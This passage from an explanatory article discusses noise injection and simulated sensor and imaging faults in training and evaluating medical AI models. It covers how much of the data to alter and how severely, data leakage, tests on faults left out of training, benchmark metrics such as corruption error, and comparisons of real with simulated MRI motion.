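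The networks trained with 0%, 20%, 60% and 100% altered images were tested on sets in which between 20% and 100% of the images were altered. For each combination of fault and share of altered images, the errors were averaged over 200 versions of the test set, each with a different random choice of images to alter.

Networks trained on clean data misclassified about 15.3% of clean test images. Altering 20% of the training images did not noticeably raise this error rate. The rate rose by less than 3 percentage points in every condition with up to 60% of the images altered, and larger increases appeared only at 80% and 100%. Most of the errors on clean images were false alarms. In the worst training condition, 67.6% of positive results were correct, not much better than the 62.5% that would result from labelling every child ill.

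The networks trained on clean data got steadily worse as the share of rotated, tilted or blurred test images rose. Noise reduced their performance less, and contrast changes hardly affected it. Most of the networks trained on altered images performed almost the same whatever share of the test images was altered. Networks with 20% of their training images altered did about as well as those with 60% or 100%. Chuah and colleagues conclude that there was no linear relationship between the share of training images altered and performance on altered test images.

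For rotation, tilt and blur, the comparison with ordinary training gave a *p*-value of 0.000977 (1/1,024). This is the smallest value the one-sided test can produce with ten pairs, and it means that all ten networks improved. The networks all learned from the same images, so the result doesn't show whether the improvement would appear at other hospitals.

In a further test, the researchers altered 10% of the training images with each of the five faults and left half unaltered. They then gave each fault a 50% chance of appearing in each test image, so test images had an average of 2.5 faults and only about one in 32 had none. The error was 9.9 percentage points lower than with training on clean data, and 5.2 points lower when the researchers repeated the test with 500-by-500-pixel breast ultrasound images. No training image had more than one fault, so what the networks learned from single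 faults still helped when faults overlapped. The ultrasound test set had only 156 images, so the 5.2-point drop amounts to about eight images.

The experiment supports starting with a modest share, but it can't establish that 20% is the right one. The researchers varied the share only on X-rays shrunk to 28 by 28 pixels, which removes most of the fine detail that noise or blur would hide in a full-size image. They also kept the severity settings fixed. Every fault was simulated, and all the tests except the mixed condition were matched.

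Their results also show how a partly altered test set can hide a failure. With 20% of the test images rotated, tilted or blurred, the networks trained on clean data still had an error below 20%, which the paper calls acceptable. But if the error on the unaltered images was 15.3%, the networks could have got 38% of the altered images wrong and still had a total error below 20%. That is slightly worse than calling every child ill, which would get 37.5% wrong. Developers should report the error on altered examples separately, whatever share of the test set they alter.

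### Where the benefit levels off

In a more recent experiment, Ramírez-Agudelo, Gorea and colleagues (2026) tested smaller shares. For *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification*, they altered 0%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 20%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of 45,000 small photographs of animals and vehicles. They used Gaussian noise, salt-and-pepper noise and blur, each at three severities, and trained the network ten times in each condition.

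Most of the benefit came from altering the first 5–10% of the training images. A network trained on clean photographs had an accuracy of about 25% when salt-and-pepper noise covered 20% of the pixels in every test image. Altering 10–20% of the training images raised this to about 91%, and altering more added little. With the strongest blur, accuracy rose from about 20% to more than 80%.

Training with salt-and-pepper noise lowered performance on clean photographs by about one point even at the highest severity, but the stronger blurs lowered it much more. The drop also grew with the share of training images altered, as it did for the emotion recognition model in *AffectVerse*.

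The early levelling off probably depends on the network's flexibility. A linear model has to use the same weights for clean and noisy inputs, so in the earlier one-sensor example, adding noise to 10% of the examples would give less than a quarter of the benefit of adding it to all of them. A large network can respond differently to images that look noisy, and a few thousand examples may be enough for it to learn to do this.

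A percentage from a large dataset may not work for a small one. In this experiment, 5% meant 2,250 altered photographs. In a hospital dataset of 600 scans it would mean 30, and if the developers divided them among five faults, the model would get six examples of each. Altering different scans in every epoch would help, but the model would still learn from only 600 patients.

The kind of alteration may matter more than the share of the data altered. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie generated 100,000 random alterations of photographs and ranked them by how closely they resembled the corruptions in a standard test. Compared with drawing from the whole range, training only on the most similar alterations reduced the error by about one point, while training only on the least similar increased it by about five.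 A developer with limited time would probably gain more from making a simulated fault realistic than from testing whether to alter 15% or 20% of the data.

### Overfitting to one noise level

Altering every example at a fixed severity can make a model worse at anything milder. As the earlier calculation for small photographs showed, independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation *σ* in each of *d* values moves an example a distance close to

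*σ*√*d*.

The more values an example has, the less the distance between its noisy versions and the original varies in proportion to its size. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. With *σ* = 0.05 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the distance is about 19.4 and almost always falls between 19.3 and 19.5. The noisy versions lie in a thin shell around the original, so the model gets practically no examples closer to it. The same is true of a ten-second ECG with 12 leads and 500 samples a second, which has 60,000 values. With only eight vital signs, the distance varies by about a quarter, so the model gets a wider range of examples even if *σ* is fixed.

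Kireev and colleagues found that a network trained this way had its lowest loss at almost exactly the noise level used in training, and a higher loss on images with less noise. They then added noise to only half of each batch (the group of examples used for one training step). The table shows accuracy on photographs of 32 by 32 and 224 by 224 pixels, with and without simulated corruptions.

| Training | Small, clean | Small, corrupted | Large, clean | Large, corrupted |
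|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 95.1% | 74.6% | 86.6% | 47.5% |
| Noise in every image | 92.5% | 80.5% | 86.4% | 46.7% |
| Noise in half of each batch | 93.2% | 85.0% | 83.8% | 55.2% |

On the larger photographs, adding noise to every image was slightly worse than adding none. Adding it to half of them raised accuracy on corrupted images by almost eight points but lowered accuracy on clean images by nearly three.

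The noise level changed between these rows along with the share of images altered. The researchers tried several levels for each method and kept the one that scored best on the corrupted photographs. On the small photographs, the best *σ* was 0.05 with noise in every image and 0.1 with noise in half. On the larger ones, it was 0.001 with noise in every image and 0.5 with noise in half. A *σ* of 0.001 is about a quarter of one brightness step in an ordinary image file, so when every large photograph received noise, almost none worked best. Leaving half the images clean seems to have made much stronger noise usable. Because the researchers chose the levels using the same scores they reported, all the noise results probably look slightly better than they should.

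Altering half of each batch did not completely solve the problem. On the larger photographs, a network trained at *σ* = 0.5 still handled moderate noise worse than strong noise, with a loss about 1.6 times as high at *σ* = 0.2 as at *σ* = 0.45. A natural remedy is to draw a new severity for every example, from zero up to a maximum. Kireev and colleagues did not test this, but they note that an earlier study did it and describe it as falling between their two methods.

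The same advice makes sense for simulated sensor faults. A model trained only on ten-minute gaps may handle two-minute or two-hour gaps badly, although no one has shown that the effect is as strong for gaps as for Gaussian noise.

### Matching the severity

In *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness*, Siedel, Vock and colleagues (2022) tested whether it is best to train at the severity expected in use. They changed every pixel in small photographs by a random amount up to a set limit, again on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows some of their results, with accuracy averaged over 20 runs.

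| Limit in testing | Trained with no noise | Limit 0.02 | Limit 0.05 | Limit 0.11 | Limit 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 91.7% | 91.9% | 90.4% | 86.1% | 82.0% |
| 0.05 | 84.1% | 89.3% | 90.8% | 86.7% | 82.5% |
| 0.15 | 37.5% | 42.8% | 65.3% | 86.1% | 85.4% |

Networks trained at 0.11 did slightly better on the strongest noise than networks trained at 0.15, and four points better on clean photographs. Very mild training noise may have helped slightly on clean images, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Siedel and colleagues suggest training a little above the expected severity when it is low and a little below when it is high, but say this needs further study.

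The networks trained at 0.15 were more accurate on noisy photographs (85.4%) than on clean ones (82.0%). Reporting only the noisy result, or only the small difference between the two, would hide a loss of almost ten points on clean images.

Developers can't judge severity reliably by how different an image looks. Chuah and colleagues measured the similarity between altered and original X-rays on a scale where 1 means identical. Blurred images scored 0.83, noisy ones 0.68 and high-contrast ones 0.63, but blur harmed the model's performance most. Developers can therefore infer little about the right severity setting for one fault from the setting for another, and have to compare the model's errors instead.

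### When altering the data makes a model worse

*BCG-FM* (Kjaer, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a model from the company Eight Sleep, trained on bed-sensor recordings of the body's slight recoil with every heartbeat. In pretraining, the model learns to give similar numerical descriptions to recordings of the same person on different nights, without using diagnoses. A simpler model then uses these descriptions to estimate age or detect disease.

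The researchers tried clipping the signal, mixing its channels, adding Gaussian noise and hiding short intervals. The average error in estimating age was 7.193 years without these alterations, 7.332 with a light version labelled 20%, and 7.346 with a full version labelled 50%. The paper also describes the light version as low in strength, so it is unclear whether the percentages refer to the probability of an alteration, its severity or both.

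The loss in accuracy was small, about seven or eight weeks of age, and the paper does not report how much results varied between runs. It also reports a much lower error, 4.365 years, for a model trained with the same batch size in another experiment. The comparison may come from a shorter or earlier training run, so the effect on the finished model could be different.

Still, Kjaer and colleagues' explanation is plausible. A sleeper's posture, breathing and position over the sensor change from night to night, so pairs of real recordings already contain much variation. Artificial changes may have removed useful parts of the signal without adding anything new. A filter had also excluded recordings with a lot of movement or signal loss, and the researchers report no test of these versions on faulty recordings. These versions might have done better on such recordings, but the company would need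 to know how often they occur to decide whether the improvement was worth a small loss on the rest.

### How often faults occur in use

The share of training records that developers alter need not match the rate of faults where the model is used. If 1% of a clinic's ECGs have a loose electrode, altering 1% of 1,000 training records would give the model only ten examples of the fault, so altering 10% or 20% may be sensible. Whether this improves the model still depends on how often the fault occurs in the clinic.

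Suppose training on altered data raises the error on clean inputs from 8% to 9% and lowers the error on faulty inputs from 20% to 12%. The total error depends on the fraction of inputs that are faulty:

| Faulty inputs in use | Total error before | Total error after |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8.2% | 9.1% |
| 5% | 8.6% | 9.2% |
| 11.1% | 9.3% | 9.3% |
| 20% | 10.4% | 9.6% |
| 30% | 11.6% | 9.9% |

If *q* is the faulty fraction, the change adds 1 × (1 − *q*) points of error on clean inputs and removes 8*q* points on faulty ones. The total improves only if 8*q* is greater than 1 − *q*, which means that more than one input in nine must be faulty. In general, if the clean error rises by *c* and the faulty error falls by *b*, the break-even fraction is

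*c*/(*c* + *b*).

For Kireev and colleagues' results with noise in half of each batch, this calculation gives about 15% for the small photographs and 27% for the larger ones. Below those rates, the network trained without noise would make fewer mistakes overall. A hospital where 3% of recordings are faulty could therefore be worse off with a model trained with noise, even if it was reported as robust.

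The fault rate should be measured among the inputs that reach the model. If technicians repeat every badly blurred MRI scan, simulated motion of that severity prepares the model for scans it will rarely receive. The rate can also differ widely between settings, since ECGs recorded in an ambulance will be faulty more often than those recorded in a cardiology clinic.

Counting all errors equally may also be wrong. Sensors may fail more often on patients who are deteriorating, and mistakes about those patients can do more harm. If an error on a faulty input matters three times as much as one on a clean input, the break-even fraction in the example falls from 11% to 4%.

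Developers can sometimes avoid the trade-off. If software can reliably detect the fault, it can send clean inputs to the model trained on clean data and faulty inputs to the model trained on altered data. In the example, the error would be 8% on clean inputs and 12% on faulty ones, which is better than either model alone at any fault rate. A real detector will make mistakes, so developers would have to test the detector and both models together.

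### A procedure for choosing share and severity

Developers can make these choices on validation data and leave the test set untouched until the end:

1. Examine a sample of recordings from the place where people will use the model. Estimate how often each fault occurs and how severe it is. Decide how much extra error on clean inputs would be acceptable.
2. Divide the patients into training, validation and test sets before altering anything, and divide any recorded noise in the same way.
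3. Keep one clean copy of the validation set. Make further copies with each fault at mild, moderate and strong severity, and save them so that every candidate model faces the same data. Include real faulty recordings if there are any.
4. Choose two or three maximum severities for each fault. At the highest, a clinician should still be able to make the diagnosis. Draw the severity of each training example from the range between zero and the maximum.
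5. Train models with altered shares of 0%, 10%, 20% and 50% at each maximum, using the same number of training steps. Repeat each setting with several random seeds, because differences between runs can be larger than differences between shares.
6. Discard any setting that exceeds the limit on clean error. For the rest, multiply the error on clean inputs and on each fault by how often that kind of input occurs in use, and add up the results. Give more weight to errors that do more harm.
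7. Choose the setting with the lowest total. If several are nearly equal, take the one with the smallest altered share. If 0% wins, use the model trained on clean data.
8. Set the decision threshold on validation data mixed in the proportions expected in use, then run the test set once.

With three maximum severities and three random seeds, step 5 requires 30 training runs, including three without altered data. Developers of a large model may not be able to afford that. They could start by altering 20% of the data with one severity range, compare the result with training on unaltered data, and try other settings only if the error on clean data rises too much or the error on faulty data hardly falls.

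The size of the validation set also limits how precisely researchers can choose the share of data to alter. With 500 patients, an error rate of 8% has a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points, so a rise from 8% to 9% could easily be chance. Comparing the models patient by patient reduces this uncertainty, but a small hospital dataset will rarely show whether altering 15% of the data is better than altering 20%.

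## Testing on faults the model was not trained on

To find out whether noise injection has made a model robust, developers need its scores on clean data, on the faults they trained it with, and on faults they kept out of training. All three test sets can come from the same patients, as long as none of those patients' data went into training. As in the procedure for choosing share and severity, developers first divide the patients, then alter the training data and tune the model on validation data. Testing on unseen faults adds three steps:

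1. Before altering the training data, divide the kinds of fault as well. Choose some for training and reserve at least one for the final test.
2. Make three versions of the test set: one clean, one with the training faults (the matched test) and one with the reserved faults (the unseen-fault test). Save them, so that every model faces the same records.
3. Run the chosen model and a model trained only on clean data on all three versions, once.

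This gives six scores. Comparing the two models on the unseen-fault test shows whether the training helped with anything beyond the faults it included.

### Altered copies on both sides of the split

Suppose developers have ECGs from 1,000 patients, make one noisy copy of each, and randomly put 80% of the 2,000 records into the training set and the rest into the test set. For about 80% of the test records, the other version of the same ECG will be in the training set. If the developers make five altered copies of each ECG instead, about 99.97% of test records will have at least one other version in the training set.

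A model that memorises its training data can then answer partly from memory. If its accuracy on new patients is 80%, and it recognises half of the test records that have a twin in training, it will score 88% in the example with one copy. Noise injection makes recognition easier because it trains the model to give the same answer to a record and its noisy copy. Since half of the test records are noisy, the inflated score can also be mistaken for evidence of robustness.

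The inflation depends on how much the model memorises, so readers cannot correct a published score for it. Developers who suspect a leak can measure the inflation by splitting the data both ways, training the same model on each split and comparing the scores.

Even without altered copies, a patient can end up on both sides of the split, for example if they have several recordings. *Sensor-Specific Transformer (PatchTST) Ensembles with Test-Matched Augmentation* describes an entry in the 2nd WEAR challenge, a motion-sensor competition that used one-second windows. The researchers overlapped neighbouring training windows by half. If they had divided the windows at random, many validation windows would have shared half their readings with a training window. They held out whole participants instead.

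### Altering the validation images

*Development and validation of artificial intelligence models for automated periodontitis staging* (Do, Thai and colleagues, 2025) describes software that measures bone loss around the teeth on panoramic X-rays. The researchers randomly divided 500 X-rays into 375 for training, 75 for validation and 50 for testing. They then made five altered versions of each training image, using alterations that included Gaussian noise, salt-and-pepper noise and motion blur. Because they divided the X-rays first, no two sets contain versions of the same X-ray. The sets also contain different patients if nobody contributed more than one X-ray.

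The researchers also altered the validation images, but more mildly, to keep them closer to real conditions. This affects which version of the model they keep, though it is not data leakage. Their software stopped training once the validation results had not improved for 50 epochs, so the simulated faults influenced when it stopped. For a clinic whose X-rays are nearly all sharp, a version chosen this way may be slightly worse than one chosen on clean images.

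Adding simulated faults to the validation set also makes the validation and test scores hard to compare. For outlining individual teeth, the Dice score was 0.89 on the validation set and 0.81 on the test set, although the faults should have made the validation images harder. The model may have fitted the validation set too closely, or the 50 test X-rays may have been more difficult. The confidence intervals, 0.84–0.93 and 0.73–0.88, overlap. Also scoring a clean copy of the validation set would have separated the effect of the faults from the differences between patients.

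Before dividing the data, Do and colleagues had also excluded X-rays with blurring or signs of patient movement. They therefore trained the model on images with simulated motion blur but tested it on images without blur. They interpret the good results as a sign that the model copes with inconsistent image clarity, but results on clear images can't show this. They also didn't train a second model on unaltered images, so it is unclear whether the alterations helped at all.

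### Training and testing on the same faults

In the WEAR challenge, 22 people wore smartwatches on their wrists and ankles during 18 outdoor exercises, and entrants had to recognise the exercise from one second of movement data. The organisers took the test samples from four people who were not in the training data, and added simulated jitter, rescaling, small rotations and missing channels. One entry trained its networks on the same four operations, so the test included no new types of fault.

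Networks trained on clean data had a macro-F1 of 50.98% on the hidden test set, and networks trained with the simulated faults had 51.23%. Averaging the predictions of both groups gave 51.72%. In a preliminary submission, the organisers' faults had lowered a clean-trained model's score by almost four points, so the quarter-point gain from training with simulated faults recovered very little of the loss. That gain could easily be chance, because the test set had only four people.

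The researchers think the combination did best because the clean-trained networks preserve fine detail while the others guard against faults. But the combination averaged eight networks instead of four, and averaging more networks usually improves a score by itself. Comparing the combination with an average of eight clean-trained networks would have been fairer.

Even a large gain here would have been evidence about those four operations only. The model could still fail if a watch were worn upside down or a sensor were stuck at one value. The same limit applies to most of the chest X-ray tests by Chuah and colleagues.

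### Does training on one fault help with another?

The best-known evidence that training on one kind of noise may not protect against another comes from ordinary photographs. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, trained networks to sort pictures into 16 everyday categories, such as dogs, chairs and bottles. A network trained and tested on the same distortion consistently outperformed human observers. But a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise performed at chance level, about 6%, when tested on uniform noise, which shifts each pixel by a random amount within fixed limits. The two kinds of noise look much alike to people.

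*A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) reached a more optimistic conclusion. It returned to plain Gaussian noise, but tuned the standard deviation and left half of each batch clean. It also introduced a second network that learns to produce the noise that causes the most classification errors.

Mintun and colleagues then helped to explain when such training carries over. They described each alteration *t* by *f*(*t*), the average change it causes in the last hidden layer of a trained network. They then measured the distance from a test corruption *c* to the most similar training alteration *a*:

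*d* = min ‖*f*(*a*) − *f*(*c*)‖,

where the minimum runs over 100,000 random training alterations, and *f*(*c*) is an average over 100 random versions of the corruption. They trained networks with every combination of nine basic alterations, 512 combinations in all. For 12 of 15 test corruptions, the rank correlation between this distance and the error was above 0.6, so networks generally did better on corruptions that resembled something in their training.

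A training fault can resemble a test fault even when their names don't suggest it. Overlaying shifted copies of a photograph produces an image that looks much like motion blur, and training on such images helped with motion blur even though the researchers had never used motion blur in training. Developers therefore can't ensure that a fault is new to the model just by leaving it out of training.

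Mintun and colleagues also built ten new corruptions unlike those in the standard test, and set their severity so that a normally trained network had about the same error on both sets. The table shows the error on each set.

| Training | Standard corruptions | Dissimilar corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% |
| Gaussian noise in square patches | 49.3% | 56.6% |
| Noise from a second network (the 2020 method) | 48.8% | 53.9% |
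| AugMix, which overlays randomly altered copies | 49.2% | 52.4% |
| AugMix with DeepAugment, which distorts images through another network | 41.0% | 48.3% |

Adding noise in patches reduced the error by almost nine points on the standard corruptions but by only one on the new ones. The broader methods kept more of their benefit. (The 2020 method and DeepAugment had different training settings from the rest, so small differences between rows mean little.)

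Later work is consistent with this. *Diverse Gaussian Noise Consistency Regularization for Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration* (2021) varies the strength of the noise in training to avoid overfitting to one level. It reports better results than varied augmentation on new kinds of noise. When the two methods are combined, it reports close to the best results on other unforeseen corruptions. *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* (2026) uses the 2018 data, taking networks trained on a single distortion and testing them on all twelve kinds.

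For a medical developer, this means reserving a fault for testing whose mechanism differs from those in the training data. If a model was trained on Gaussian noise, motion or a lost channel would be a better test than speckle, which is too similar. Mintun and colleagues also recommend using different fault types for validation and testing. If developers keep adjusting the training until the model does well on a reserved fault, they have in effect trained it on that fault.

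### One toolkit for training and testing

*MedMNIST-C* (Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig, 2024) brought this kind of testing to medical images. The benchmark covers 12 datasets and applies faults suited to each, such as air bubbles on microscope slides and dark corners in photographs of skin. Each fault has five levels of severity.

The same software can also alter training images. For each image, it randomly picks one fault or none and draws a severity from the range used in the test. A developer who trains with this software and then reports a benchmark score has run a matched test, because the training and test faults come from the same code with the same limits. A model could therefore also benefit from learning patterns specific to the simulator.

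Di Salvo and colleagues sorted the faults into five categories (digital, noise, blur, colour and task-specific) and tested networks on categories left out of training. They compared the results with those from training on every category and from RandAugment, a general method that randomly changes image properties such as contrast and sharpness. The table shows AUC on the corrupted test images, in percentage points, for five of the datasets and the average of all 12.

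| Images | No alterations | Gain, RandAugment | Gain, tested category left out | Gain, all categories in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast ultrasound | 73.4 | 6.7 | 8.5 | 12.7 |
| Skin | 78.1 | 4.1 | 6.8 | 16.3 |
| Retina | 70.8 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 8.5 |
| Chest X-ray | 66.2 | 3.2 | 4.7 | 10.1 |
| Tissue microscopy | 82.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 9.3 |
| Average of all 12 | 84.1 | 3.9 | 4.0 | 9.2 |

The average gain fell by more than half when the tested category of fault was left out of training. The remaining gain was almost the same as the gain from RandAugment, which uses no medical knowledge. The comparison slightly favors RandAugment, because RandAugment includes brightness and contrast changes that also appear in the test. Still, carefully simulating medical faults seems to help mainly with the faults that were simulated.

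A benchmark score is therefore hard to interpret unless the developers state which of its faults they used in training. *On the Robustness of Medical Vision-Language Models* sets a stricter rule for its own benchmark, MediMeta-C, which is that developers should use it only for testing and train only on clean images.

### Scores relative to another model

Both benchmarks use a measure called corruption error, which divides a model's errors by those of a reference model. In MedMNIST-C the reference is AlexNet, an early image recognition network. For corruption *c*, with severities *s* from 1 to 5,

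corruption error = 100 × Σₛ *E*(model, *c*, *s*) / Σₛ *E*(AlexNet, *c*, *s*).

Here *E* is the balanced error, or 1 minus the average accuracy across classes. A score below 100 means fewer errors than AlexNet. A second version, the relative corruption error, first subtracts each model's error on clean images, so it measures how much performance drops.

Dividing by a reference model's result keeps one very hard corruption from dominating the average, but it can give a model that lost less accuracy overall a worse score than the reference. In MedMNIST-C, VGG16's balanced accuracy fell 14.6 points, from 80.5% to 65.9%, and that of AlexNet, the reference, fell 15.8. Yet VGG16's relative corruption error was 114, and a score above 100 suggests a larger loss than AlexNet's. This can happen because the benchmark calculates a ratio for every corruption and then averages the ratios. If AlexNet loses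 1 point under one corruption and 20 under another, and a second model loses 3 and 10, the ratios are 300 and 50. Their average is 175, although the second model lost less in total.

The results for RobustMedCLIP show a more serious problem. Researchers at MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi, made this model by adjusting about 1% of the parameters of BioMedCLIP, an existing model that matches medical images with text, using up to 10% of the clean training images. The university's article *When medical AI meets messy reality* (2025) reports that on blood cell images, the corruption error fell from 112% to 70% and accuracy on clean images rose from 8% to 80%.

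Those figures are correct, but the 70% is relative to CLIP, a general model from OpenAI that classified only about 18% of the images correctly. RobustMedCLIP's own accuracy fell from 80% on clean images to 43% on corrupted ones. CLIP's accuracy hardly changed under corruption, but it had little room to fall, since guessing among the eight types of cell would be right 12.5% of the time.

The blood cell results support the article's point that high accuracy on clean images doesn't guarantee robustness. When the researchers raised the share of clean training images from 7% to 10%, accuracy rose from 73.3% to 80.1% on clean images but fell from 44.8% to 42.7% on corrupted ones.

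On the breast ultrasound images from MedMNIST-C, the model UniMedCLIP had the best corruption error. Its accuracy was 73.08% on clean images and under each of the seven corruptions, almost certainly because it gave the same answer for all 156 images. The comparison used ordinary accuracy; balanced accuracy would have been 50%, which would have revealed the problem.

The same thing seems to have happened with photographs of the retina. A model that always gave the more common of the two answers would be right about 79% of the time. RobustMedCLIP scored 79.4% on clean images and 71.6% on corrupted ones, while CLIP scored about 79% on both. CLIP was more robust as measured by corruption error, but neither model's scores show that it could detect eye disease. Developers should report balanced accuracy, or sensitivity and specificity, for each fault alongside any relative score.

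### Leaving out one fault at a time

Reserving a single fault gives only one result, which may depend on the choice of fault. In a leave-one-fault-out test, developers repeat the experiment with each kind of fault in turn:

1. Group the faults by mechanism. For an ECG model, the groups might be mains hum, baseline wander, muscle noise, electrode motion and lost signal.
2. Train one model on clean data and one with all the groups.
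3. For each group, train another model with that group left out. Spread its examples over the other groups, so that the altered share stays the same.
4. Test these models on the group left out, using the same patients and severities.
5. Report every group separately, including the worst.

With five groups and three random seeds, this takes 21 training runs. For each group, developers can then calculate how much of the benefit survives:

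benefit kept = (*S*(left out) − *S*(clean)) / (*S*(all) − *S*(clean)),

where each *S* is a model's score on that group. Suppose the AUC-ROC under electrode motion is 0.70 after clean training, 0.86 after training with every group and 0.74 with electrode motion left out. The model has kept 0.04 of a gain of 0.16, or 25%. The averages from MedMNIST-C give 43%, but only 10% for tissue microscopy. A negative figure means that training on the other faults did harm.

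*Pre-Deployment Robustness Stress Testing for CT Segmentation Systems* (Kang, Chung and colleagues, 2026) tests how well software outlines organs in corrupted CT scans. Its training method, RAMP, gives 85% of the training images between two and four faults each, from a pool of 13. The main test used the same 13 faults as the training. On a dataset with five organs, RAMP had an average Dice score of 0.753 on corrupted scans, compared with 0.610 for nnU-Net, a widely used segmentation program. On clean scans, RAMP scored 0.816, lower than nnU-Net's 0.874.

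RAMP's results varied widely between faults, which the average does not show. On six of the 13 faults, it did better than the best of four other training methods for that fault. It did worse on the other seven, including blur and motion blur. Its largest gain, from 0.293 to 0.702, was on salt-and-pepper noise, which CT scanners rarely produce.

Kang and colleagues then left each of eight faults out of training in turn and tested on the missing one. The Dice scores were between 0.781 and 0.818 for the five organs, and they conclude that RAMP does not simply memorise the faults. This is weak evidence, because these scores and those from the main test probably come from different conditions. Leaving a fault out of training should not make a model better at handling it, yet 14 of 16 scores across two datasets were higher with the fault left out. On Gaussian noise, for example, the score was 0.803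 with the fault left out but 0.700 in the main test, where the model had trained on it.

The paper also gives no score here for a model trained without faults, so readers can't tell how much of the benefit of fault training remains when the tested fault is left out. Faults similar to the one left out stayed in the training data. When the researchers left out Gaussian noise, the pool still contained Rician-like noise, speckle and a compound fault that includes Gaussian noise. Leaving out all the noise types together would have been a harder and more informative test.

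### Using radiologists to set the severity

A low score on an unseen fault may mean the model is fragile, or that the fault has removed the information needed for a diagnosis. Human readers can help distinguish the two. In *DreamOn*, Lerch, Huber and colleagues (2024) asked four radiologists to classify breast ultrasound images as normal, benign or malignant. Each radiologist read 210 images, 30 without added noise and 30 at each of six levels of Gaussian noise. The noise doubled from one level to the next, and the researchers set the highest level so that most models would do no better than guessing.

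DreamOn is a training method that adds synthetic images blending two of the three classes. None of the training methods in the study added Gaussian noise, so this tested every model on a fault it had not been trained on. The table shows the median balanced accuracy at the three highest noise levels, where guessing would give 33.3%.

| Noise level | Trained on original images only | DreamOn | Radiologists |
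|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 44.2% | 55.1% | 66.7% |
| 5 | 41.3% | 44.7% | 61.7% |
| 6 | 34.7% | 45.3% | 58.4% |

All the models did better than the radiologists on images without noise. At noise level 6, the model trained on the original images was close to guessing, but the radiologists were still right more than half the time, so the images still contained useful information that a better model could in principle have used. If the radiologists had also been guessing, we could have learned little about the model from the result.

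Level 6 may still be too severe for a realistic test. Agreement between the radiologists fell from 0.68 at level 2 to 0.38 at level 6, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Each level also had only 30 images, so one reader's accuracy has a standard error of about nine percentage points. This may be why the radiologists appeared to improve as the noise rose from level 1 to level 3.

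Developers who have clinicians check their altered images can use the same comparison to set the maximum severity at the strongest level where the clinicians still do nearly as well as on clean images. The clinicians should also be able to reject an image. Lerch and colleagues required an answer for every image, but a hospital radiologist who received a level 6 image would probably ask for another scan.

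## Comparing simulated faults with real ones

Testing a model on a simulated fault that was left out of its training shows whether it can handle an unfamiliar simulation, but not whether it can handle a real fault. A simulated head movement and a real one can look equally bad to a person but affect a model differently, so developers need recordings of both to measure the difference.

### Recording the same person twice

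The most direct comparison is a paired design, in which researchers record the same person with and without the fault, a few minutes apart. For example, a volunteer lies still for one MRI scan and nods during the next. The researchers then add simulated motion to the still scan, as severe as the real motion, and run the model on all three versions. The person and the scanner stay the same, so if the model does worse on the real fault than on the simulated one, the simulator has probably missed something.

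Suppose a model that detects tumours is right for 92 of 100 patients on still scans, 88 with simulated motion and 79 with real motion. Real motion lowers accuracy by 13 percentage points and simulated motion by only 4, so a test with simulated motion would detect less than a third of the loss.

Matching the severity of real faults is difficult. *Automated detection of motion artifacts in brain MR images using deep learning* (2024) describes a motion detector trained on simulated scans. Labels based on the simulator's settings were sometimes wrong because severity depends on the speed and timing of a movement as well as its size. Copying the angle of a real movement may therefore not reproduce its severity, so someone has to compare the resulting images, preferably without knowing which are simulated.

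The two recordings also never match exactly. The head lies at a slightly different angle, and the "still" scan may contain some motion. For ECGs, where no two heartbeats are identical, it would be better to put two sensors on the same person and disturb only one. The glucose monitor studies similarly compared sensor readings with blood samples taken at the same time.

Developers of brain MRI software can start with MR-ART, a public dataset. According to *Interpretable Motion Artificat Detection in structural Brain MRI* (2026), it contains scans of 148 healthy adults, taken with no motion, slight motion and severe motion, and experts rated all the scans. *DIMA* (2025) also uses simulated data that another group made from MR-ART, with four simulated versions of each motion-free scan. *DIMA* warns that the MR-ART volunteers moved on purpose, whereas patients move unintentionally and often irregularly.

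### Real and simulated head motion

Wang, Klug and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Evaluation of MRI Motion Correction*, compared real and simulated motion. They scanned eight healthy people four times each, once lying still and three times with instructed movements such as nodding, shaking the head or moving the chin towards the chest. The volunteers moved up to three times during a scan of 2 minutes 40 seconds. The dataset, PMoC3D, includes the raw k-space measurements, which many motion correction methods need.

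The researchers simulated motion in motion-free brain scans from another public dataset, Calgary Campinas. They imitated the instructed movements, added small random shifts and rotations, and copied the order in which the PMoC3D scanner collects its data. They then chose eight real scans with severe motion and eight simulated ones of similar severity, and corrected all 16 with MotionTTT, a method that estimates how the head moved and reconstructs the image accordingly.

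A person who did not know which scans were real compared each corrected real scan with each corrected simulated one. In 75% of the 64 pairs, the real scan had clearly more artifacts left, and in the rest the two were about equal. Wang and colleagues conclude that tests on simulated motion systematically exaggerate how well correction methods work.

The result comes from only one annotator and one correction method. The 64 pairs reuse the same 16 scans, so they contain much less information than 64 pairs from separate scans would. The study measured the quality of corrected images, but leftover artifacts do not necessarily change a diagnosis.

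The comparison was not fully paired either, because the simulated scans came from different people and a different dataset. MotionTTT's network had been trained on Calgary Campinas data, which the simulated scans resembled more closely than the real ones did. Some of the difference may therefore come from the change of dataset, and the rest could come from physical effects that rigid-body simulation leaves out.

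Wang and colleagues still consider simulation useful for comparing methods. They also recommend it for mild motion, because the real "motion-free" scan is then a poor reference. In one case, the corrected scan was partly cleaner than the reference, which had faint rings.

Another of their results supports using simulation for training. They trained a network on simulated motion to measure how much a scan differs from its reference. On real scans with moderate or severe motion, its ranking closely matched a human judge's (rank correlation 0.95). The simulated artifacts were evidently realistic enough to teach a network to rank real ones, even though they were too easy to remove.

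### Training on simulated or real motion

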